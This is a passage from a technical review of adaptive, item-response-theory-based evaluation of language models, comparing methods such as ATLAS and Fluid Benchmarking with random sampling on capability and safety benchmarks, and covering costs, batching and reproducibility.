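| TruthfulQA | ATLAS, target 0.1 | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 |
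| TruthfulQA | ATLAS, target 0.3 | 30 | 0.071 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | Random | 100 | 0.240 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | ATLAS, target 0.1 | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | ATLAS, target 0.3 | 30 | 0.165 | 2.1 |

On TruthfulQA, ATLAS had a much smaller error in ability than 100 random questions did, but a slightly larger error in accuracy. On WinoGrande, more than doubling the length of the adaptive test reduced the error in accuracy by only 0.2 points, so imprecise ability estimates can't be the main problem there. A plain average of 100 random answers has an expected error of at most 4.0 points, reached when the model's accuracy is 50%. Every IRT method in the WinoGrande comparison had a larger error. The adaptive test still looks good for its length, since a plain average of 32 answers would have an expected error of about 6 points for a model with 75% accuracy.

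The error also grew when the new models differed from those used for calibration. On ARC, a set of science questions, the error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2–3.4 points to 4.4–4.5 when Li, Tang and colleagues left the Mixtral family out of the calibration. It rose by about as much when they calibrated only on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

The share of questions a model gets right in an adaptive test is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the full question bank. Qwen2.5-72B got 56% of its 32 adaptive medical questions right, compared with 73% of the full bank. Ling and colleagues also warn that an adaptively chosen subset may not represent the whole benchmark.

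### Questions with low discrimination

Adaptive tests rarely use questions with low discrimination, and some systems remove them beforehand. ATLAS drops a question if its correlation with the total score is below 0.1, or if more than 95% of earlier answers to it were correct. Balkır and colleagues drop questions on which weaker models tend to score higher than stronger ones.

Many of these questions are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, strong models lose marks for being right, so the question doesn't separate them from weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in random 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, and 0.01 in adaptive tests of the same length.

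But a sound question can also have low discrimination if it tests something the rest of the bank doesn't. Suppose a bank is 90% mathematics and 10% law, and the two skills are unrelated. The single ability scale will mostly reflect mathematics, the law questions will have discrimination near zero, and an adaptive test will hardly ever ask them. If earlier models averaged 50% on law and a new one gets 90%, its predicted accuracy on the whole bank will be about 4 points too low. Content balancing would ensure that the model answered some law questions, but those answers would still hardly affect η.

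Removing weak questions does seem to help measure a shared skill. Li, Tang and colleagues ranked models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU. The two rankings correlated at 0.50 when based on accuracy and 0.74 when based on ability. For college and high-school chemistry, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.90. These results support using ability to predict performance on related questions, but not to estimate the official benchmark score, which includes the faulty, easy and odd questions. In the example bank, if earlier models had done slightly better on the 6,000 easier questions, the 95% filter would have removed them all, and the model's measured accuracy would have fallen from 77% to 50%.

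Weighting by discrimination also changes which models count as equal. On WinoGrande, two models had the same accuracy, 83.3%, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. Li, Tang and colleagues explain that the first did better on harder questions, which were also more discriminating. In the two-parameter model, only differences in discrimination could produce this gap between models that answered the same questions. The guessing parameter, if anything, reduces the credit for a right answer to a hard question. Whether the first model is better depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the skill that most of the questions share or the number of questions answered correctly.

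### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive selection on models still in training. A developer evaluates such a model repeatedly, and its ability changes so much that no fixed set of questions suits it throughout. The study used checkpoints (saved versions) of six models: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. Each model had 61 to 94 checkpoints. The benchmarks were ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande.

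Fluid Benchmarking always selects the question with the most Fisher information and reports η. It uses a separate two-parameter response model for each benchmark, fitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard results of 102 language models other than the six being tested. The 102 exclude relatives of those six and any model with further training after the initial stage. Response models with several abilities, or with one ability for all the benchmarks together, gave worse results.

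The experiment includes random questions scored in two ways, which separates the effect of scoring from the effect of selection. Three measures describe the quality of the scores. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its accuracy rank on another that tests the same skill, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Total variation is the sum of the jumps in score between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the overall change during training, so it is high for a noisy curve. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between training time and score.

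| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Total variation (lower is better) | Random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
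| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | Random, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random, IRT ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy. At 100 questions, this change reduces rank distance by 6.3, and choosing the questions adaptively reduces it by another 1.9. At 500 questions, adaptive selection makes almost no difference. Adaptive selection has a much larger effect on noise in the training curve. At 100 questions, it reduces total variation by 11.7, compared with 2.0 from the change in scoring.

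This helps explain an earlier complaint that IRT makes benchmark scores noisier. The fixed, IRT-based 100-question subsets from tinyBenchmarks had a good rank distance of 9.8, but their total variation of 30.5 was worse than that of plain accuracy on random questions. A fixed subset can't adjust to a model as it improves. Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test once it reached a target standard error, using OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag. The test needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

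Adaptive ability scores were steadier and predicted ranks on related benchmarks better, which is what a developer watching a training run needs. But none of the three measures compares an estimate with the model's accuracy on the full benchmark, so the results don't show how well the method would estimate θ.

Calibration also limits how well the method can test models much stronger than those used to calibrate it. If none of the 102 models answered certain questions correctly, the response model cannot rank those questions by difficulty and gives them all the same maximum value. A much stronger new model would quickly reach those questions, and there would be no good basis for selecting among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

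### Graded answers and unequal costs

Evaluators score many tasks, such as summarisation and translation, on a scale rather than as right or wrong. Balkır and colleagues convert these scores to numbers between 0 and 1. In their model, the expected score is μ = σ(η − b) and its variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. Setting k = 1 gives the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. They use μ(1 − μ)/k as the information, so 1/k replaces a², and the rest of the adaptive test stays the same. On average, their scoring methods corresponded to a discrimination of about 3, so one graded answer at μ = 0.5 gave roughly ten times as much information as a right-or-wrong answer with a = 1.

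Their aim is to rank several models, and they say explicitly that they want the ranking a full evaluation would give, with η only as a step towards it. Testing stops when the computer is 95% confident about the order of every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out. Until then, it picks among the models in unresolved pairs the one with the highest value of

SE² / [(n + 1) × cost per question]

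where n is the number of questions that the model has already answered. Testing either model in a pair helps to separate them, so the budget goes further on the cheaper one.

Balkır and colleagues tried this on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, ranking four models at a time after calibrating on 17 others. The adaptive test used about 2% of the questions. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, averaged 0.75 for the adaptive test, 0.62 for random questions under the same budget, and 0.71 for a fixed set of highly discriminating questions. This means that, of the six pairs in each ranking, the adaptive test got about 5.3 right on average, compared with 4.9 for random questions and 5.1 for the fixed set. The adaptive test and the fixed set each won on four of the nine combinations. When the models came from families absent from the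 calibration, the fixed set ranked them perfectly or almost perfectly on six combinations, but roughly in reverse on both TruthfulQA combinations, where the adaptive test still had a τ of 0.57 and 0.87. The fixed set's average τ was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the adaptive test.

Of the pairs of models that the adaptive test ranked with confidence, it ranked 99% correctly. It left 51% of all pairs as ties, though only 26% were tied in the full evaluation. The 2% figure also excludes the work of calibration, which the savings offset after about 70 further models.

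Questions can also differ in price. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that a question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. They divide the information from each question by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that earlier models used on it. Suppose the three questions in the worked example need 1,000, 4,000 and 500 tokens. The information per thousand tokens is 0.25, 0.20 and 0.21, so the computer selects question 1 instead of question 2. For the prediction-corrected estimate of accuracy, the equivalent rule makes the selection probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)/cost), so an expensive question is less likely to be selected, but its probability never falls to zero.

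Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their response model describes each of these models by one general ability and three narrower ones. A question can be informative about an ability that hardly matters for the target tasks, so they choose the questions that would most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions on those tasks. After a new model had answered 16 questions, its predicted accuracy on 112 tasks it had not seen was off by less than 7 points on average. Some of that error was unavoidable, because the true score for each task was estimated from only 128 answers.

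Dividing by token count reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions only because they used the fewest tokens did not work well. Once the test reached about 64 questions, simpler selection methods, such as spreading the questions evenly over the tasks, were no better than random selection, but the adaptive method still was. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each task beat the response model. The main experiments excluded reasoning models, whose answers vary much more in length, although a preliminary analysis suggested that the results would carry over to them.

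The length of a model's answers may help in estimating its ability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that the more able ones wrote longer chains of reasoning. Adding length to the response model gave more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong answers alone. But this relies on a pattern across models, and a strong model that reasons briefly would get a lower estimate than its answers justify. In accuracy sampling, an evaluator could use length to improve the forecasts without that risk, because the weighted correction would remove the bias.

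## How adaptive selection compares with random sampling in experiments

A fair test compares adaptive selection with a random sample of the same number of questions, scored by the same method. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 questions and up to 192 models. The benchmarks check whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look dangerous, and avoid stating falsehoods. A response counts as correct if the benchmark rewards it.

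### Adaptive tests on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models 20 times, each time calibrating a two-parameter response model on three quarters of them and treating the rest as new. The adaptive test always selected the question with the most Fisher information. A regression fitted to the calibration models then predicted the full benchmark score from the short test's score and the estimated ability. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of questions at each test length and applied the same regression, so any difference in error comes from the choice of questions.

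With ten questions, the adaptive test's error was 18 to 34% lower than the random sample's on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 questions, it was 4 to 21% lower. With 50, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

The advantage lasted longer for a combined score covering the whole suite. With 25 questions, the adaptive test's error was 22% lower than random sampling's, and a random sample needed about 55 questions to match it. Beyond 100 questions, the two methods were too close to tell apart. A fixed set of informative questions also beat random sampling with 10 to 50 questions, then fell behind.

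The definition of the combined score mattered as much as the choice of questions. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests, and models that do well on it tend to do badly on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals. In a plain average of all eight benchmarks, these differences partly cancel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging. The table shows how well 25 questions reproduced the full ranking of new models, as a rank correlation:

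| Combined score | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Reversing the scoring of one benchmark improved estimates from a random sample more than switching to adaptive selection did. The reversed score is easier to estimate because it mostly measures how readily a model refuses requests. But it gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so an evaluator who wants models to be both safe and useful may not want it.

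Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking's selection rule to six safety benchmarks. They looked at rankings only. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models and asked how many questions it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions the adaptive test needed | Adaptive correlation | Random correlation at that length | Longest test at which adaptive led or tied |
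|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 234 |

The AIR-Bench result is a 99.9% saving, but a rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models is a loose standard. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on, every model would be in the wrong place, but the correlation would still be 0.94.

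On SafetyBench, adaptive selection beat random sampling at first but then improved little. With 19 questions, it reached about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random sampling. With 3,000, it reached only 0.82, while random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556. Poor calibration is a likely cause. Results existed for only 29 models, and ten were held out, which left 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 questions.

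The two studies' results differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection. They measured rankings instead of score errors, used 400 questions instead of 296, and calibrated on 67 models instead of up to 144. A quarter of their models also had safety scores of 95% or higher, so those models' scores were close together. Any of these factors could explain the different results.

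### Why a random sample catches up

Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the pattern on AIR-Bench to its small number of highly discriminating questions. Adaptive selection uses those first and then has to continue with ordinary ones, while a growing random sample includes more of the discriminating questions by chance. By about 50 questions, random sampling was performing nearly as well as adaptive selection.

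This suggests that adaptive tests should help most when discrimination varies widely between questions. Spagliardi and colleagues propose checking the ratio of discrimination's standard deviation to its mean. The ratio was above 0.9 on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP, where adaptive selection did well at small sizes. But adaptive selection also helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where the ratio was only 0.46, and did not help on HarmBench, where the ratio was 0.61. An evaluator can use the ratio as a hint, but it does not replace a test on held-out models.

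Some of the questions' apparent discrimination is also chance error from calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating questions in one half and measured them again in the other. Those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical penalty on extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%, so the questions that an adaptive test prefers were still less informative than estimated.

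### When new models are stronger than earlier ones

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 ways of estimating accuracy, including the average score on randomly chosen questions, on 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. In the main experiments, each new model answered 50 questions. All the methods choose their questions before the new model answers any, so the study tests prediction and advance selection, not adaptive selection.

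In one set of trials, a random three quarters of the models served as the earlier models and the rest as the new ones. In another, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in points for five of the methods:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
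|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, corrected forecasts | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the earlier ones, a regression on 50 random questions cut the error by 37%. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best set of questions increased the reduction only to 42%. Several methods that choose questions by clustering or optimisation did worse than the regression on a random sample. This agrees with the finding from adaptive methods that prediction usually contributes more than the choice of questions.

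When the new models were stronger, nine of the ten alternatives had a larger average error than the plain average. Regression was among the worst, and quadrupling the number of questions hardly reduced its error. This can happen if, for example, no earlier model answered any of the hardest 20% of questions correctly. Those questions then don't help predict the earlier models' totals, so a ridge regression gives them no weight. If a new model gets 90% of the other questions and 60% of the hardest ones right, its accuracy is 84%, but the regression will predict about 72%. Asking more of the hardest questions would not correct this error.

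The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting, the method in the last row. It is the prediction-corrected estimate with uniform sampling, but Zhang and colleagues fitted the forecasts to the same answers they used for the correction. This can give the estimate a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With stronger models and 50 questions, the method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, by 12.6% on average. With 200 questions, the gain was only 2.3%.

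Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the earlier ones, counting only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two models with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for less similar models. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, corrected forecasts with 50 questions were more accurate overall than a plain average of 100 questions, but less accurate for the least similar models.

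The paper's claim that a plain average of twice as many questions beats every other method is too strong. In its own results for similar models, regression on 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100. Doubling the sample is still sensible when an evaluator has no response matrix or expects the new model to be unusual.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that careful selection helps when new models resemble the earlier ones. Their method first picks the question most informative about a model's total score. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of information about the total score to average overlap with the questions already picked. Combined with kernel ridge regression, the method beat both random questions and the 10,000-sample search on benchmarks marked right or wrong, provided there were at least 30 earlier models.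 It was still generally the best when they held out whole model families, but by a smaller margin. For stronger new models, they too found that corrected forecasts worked best.

### What carries over to adaptive methods

An adaptive method typically uses forecasts both to choose questions and to estimate the score. If it reports the average forecast without a correction, as ATLAS does, it can underrate a strong model, as a regression can. The prediction-corrected estimate avoids that bias, but bad forecasts still lead the method to choose questions from the wrong part of the bank.

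Adaptive selection has an advantage over a fixed subset when a new model is much stronger than the earlier ones. Bowyer and colleagues warn that such a model may get every question in a fixed subset right. An adaptive test would move to harder questions after the first few answers, as far as its calibration allows it to rank them by difficulty.

None of these studies ran the same test on an adaptive method, with only weak models as history and only strong ones to evaluate. The closest test was of Factorized Active Querying, which kept most of its advantage after Wu and colleagues removed the newest half of the models in its history. That test is milder because newer models on a public leaderboard may be small or weak.

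### How close two models can be

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) studies how well very small sets of questions rank pairs of models. It defines the minimum detectable accuracy difference as the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which a small set orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time. It compares random sampling with four ways of choosing a fixed set using up to 300 earlier models.

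With ten questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 on GPQA. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the limit was 6 points according to the main text and 4 according to the abstract. Anchor Points did best at this size. It groups questions that earlier models answered with similar confidence and asks one from each group. The other methods did much worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points to rank models reliably, and random sampling needed 20.

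At about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with all four methods, and every method could rank models 2 points apart. On GPQA, which has only 448 questions, both were already true at 200. Anchor Points had the worst results at 1,000 questions. At that size, nearly half of the method's 1,000 groups on MMLU-Pro contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark, so a few questions had to represent many others.

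The example models A and B show why 250 random questions can be enough by this standard. Their accuracies are 77% and 75%, and they disagree on a tenth of the bank. If both answer the same 250 random questions, A comes out ahead in about 82% of samples, and in the rest B leads or the two tie. With ten questions, A leads in only about 35% of samples, and the models tie in almost half.

Whether a short test is enough therefore depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, most of which scored between 27 and 40%. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to tell two models apart, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods. The leading model was easier to place than a model in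 the middle, because two thirds of its rivals were more than 5 points away, compared with one third for the middle model.

### Why large savings and small advantages can both be true

Many of the largest reported savings compare an adaptive test with the full benchmark. Using 25 adaptive questions instead of all 5,067 in the safety suite saves 99.5%, but 55 random questions give the same error and save 98.9%. Most of the saving therefore comes from accepting an estimate instead of running the full benchmark. Adaptive selection saves the other 30 questions by reducing the number needed from 55 to 25.

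Studies also differ in how they estimate accuracy from the random sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same regression for the random sample as for the adaptive test. If they had used a plain average for the random sample, the benefit of the regression would have been wrongly attributed to adaptive selection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the regression alone was worth 37%. Ling and colleagues recommend that comparisons use the same budget, the same target and a matched random or stratified sample.

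The budget matters because errors shrink in different ways. Suppose a corrected adaptive method always doubles the effective sample size. An uncorrected adaptive test quadruples it, but also has a calibration error of 3 points that further questions can't reduce. For a model with an accuracy of 77%, the typical errors in points would be:

| Questions asked | Random sample, plain average | Corrected adaptive method | Uncorrected adaptive test |
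|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The uncorrected test is the best at first, but random sampling overtakes it at about 150 questions. The corrected method stays ahead of random sampling, though its advantage falls from 3.9 points to 0.4. An advantage of 0.4 points may be too small to change a ranking, but at 1,000 questions the method still saves asking another 1,000. The difference between corrected and uncorrected methods would explain why random sampling can catch up with adaptive tests within 50 or 100 questions, while Factorized Active Querying still gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling at budgets of 300 to 3,000. However, Hsu and Shekhar's simulations showed that a correction doesn't guarantee a gain.

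The comparison also depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to estimate their accuracy. A short test may put models in nearly the right order even if every score is 5 points too high, so a high rank correlation from a handful of questions doesn't show that the accuracy estimates are good.

### Waiting and batching

Unlike a fixed sample, an adaptive procedure has to wait for answers before choosing more questions. Suppose each answer takes a minute and the provider allows 50 requests at a time. A fixed sample of 400 questions then takes eight minutes, while asking them one by one takes 6 hours and 40 minutes.

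Sending questions in batches recovers most of that time. The evaluator can draw 50 questions using the same forecasts and selection probabilities, send them together, and update both after all the answers arrive. If questions are sampled with replacement, the prediction-corrected estimate stays unbiased, because the forecasts and probabilities still depend only on answers from earlier batches. But the forecasts improve only seven times during the run, instead of after every answer.

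Each batch also takes as long as its slowest answer, which is a bigger problem for reasoning models and long agent tasks. If one answer in 50 takes ten minutes instead of one, about five of the eight batches will contain at least one slow answer, and the adaptive run will take nearly an hour. A fixed sample would finish in under 20 minutes because the slow answers would run in parallel with the others. Ling and colleagues advise reporting elapsed time separately from the number of questions, because a method can reduce one while increasing the other.

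A fixed set of informative questions avoids the wait for answers before choosing the next question, and it can do nearly as well as an adaptive test. On AIR-Bench, the best fixed set of six questions built from item response theory had a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive test. With 38 questions, the correlations were 0.95 for the fixed set and 0.94 for the adaptive test. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend fixed sets when simplicity and comparability matter more than a small further gain in accuracy.

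### Paying for the response matrix and keeping it current

The cost of evaluating K new models has three parts, which Ling and colleagues write as

C = C(build) + C(refresh) + C(run 1) + … + C(run K)

Suppose the evaluator has to run 100 earlier models on a bank of 10,000 questions to build the response matrix, which takes a million answers. If adaptive sampling then needs 400 questions to match a random sample of 800, it saves 400 answers per new model and breaks even after 2,500 models. Running ten more models in full each year to keep the matrix current would use up the savings from another 250 models a year. The evaluator breaks even much sooner if the full results already exist, either because another organisation has published them or because the evaluator needed them for other reasons.

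Published results are useful for comparing adaptive selection with random sampling only if they include each model's result on each question, since an overall score doesn't show which questions a model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for releasing this data and uses a collection called OpenEval to show how it can help evaluators check question quality and what a benchmark measures.

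A response matrix also becomes outdated as new models appear. Ling and colleagues suggest testing for this by building a method from older models and trying it on the newest ones. If the method fails, the evaluator can update the matrix or go back to a random sample.

An online model can change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same TruthfulQA questions to one online model twice, two months apart, and 33.6% of the marks changed. Repeat runs of that model would normally have differed on only 2%, so the provider had probably changed the model or how it was run. Old answers in a response matrix may therefore come from a version of the model that no longer exists. They can still help to estimate how hard the questions are, but an evaluator shouldn't combine them with new answers when testing that model.

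### Comparing and repeating runs

If an adaptive procedure runs separately for each model, the models answer different questions, so readers can't compare them question by question. Asking every model the same adaptive sequence makes that comparison possible, but the sequence can't suit each model equally well.

Adaptive runs are also harder to repeat exactly, because a changed mark can alter every later question as well as the score, whereas in a fixed test it affects only the score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which should make answers as repeatable as possible, but the typical model's marks still changed between runs on 2.8% of questions in Do-Not-Answer and 25% in TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can change the mark. If changes were independent, a ten-question test would have about a 25% chance of at least one changed mark on Do-Not-Answer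 and 94% on TruthfulQA. These chances may be higher in practice, because adaptive tests tend to select questions that a model might get either right or wrong.

A usable record therefore has to include the order of the questions as well as the answers. Ling and colleagues call for complete logs of each test's path. To let someone else repeat the run, the evaluator should also save the model version, the prompts and marking rules, the random seed, the response matrix and the settings of the forecasting model. Checking an estimate made by sampling with replacement requires only the size of the bank and, for each step, the average forecast p̄, the forecast p(i) for the chosen question, its selection probability q(i) and the mark z(i). If the evaluator did not save the selection probabilities and can't reconstruct them, nobody can recompute the estimate, even with all the answers.
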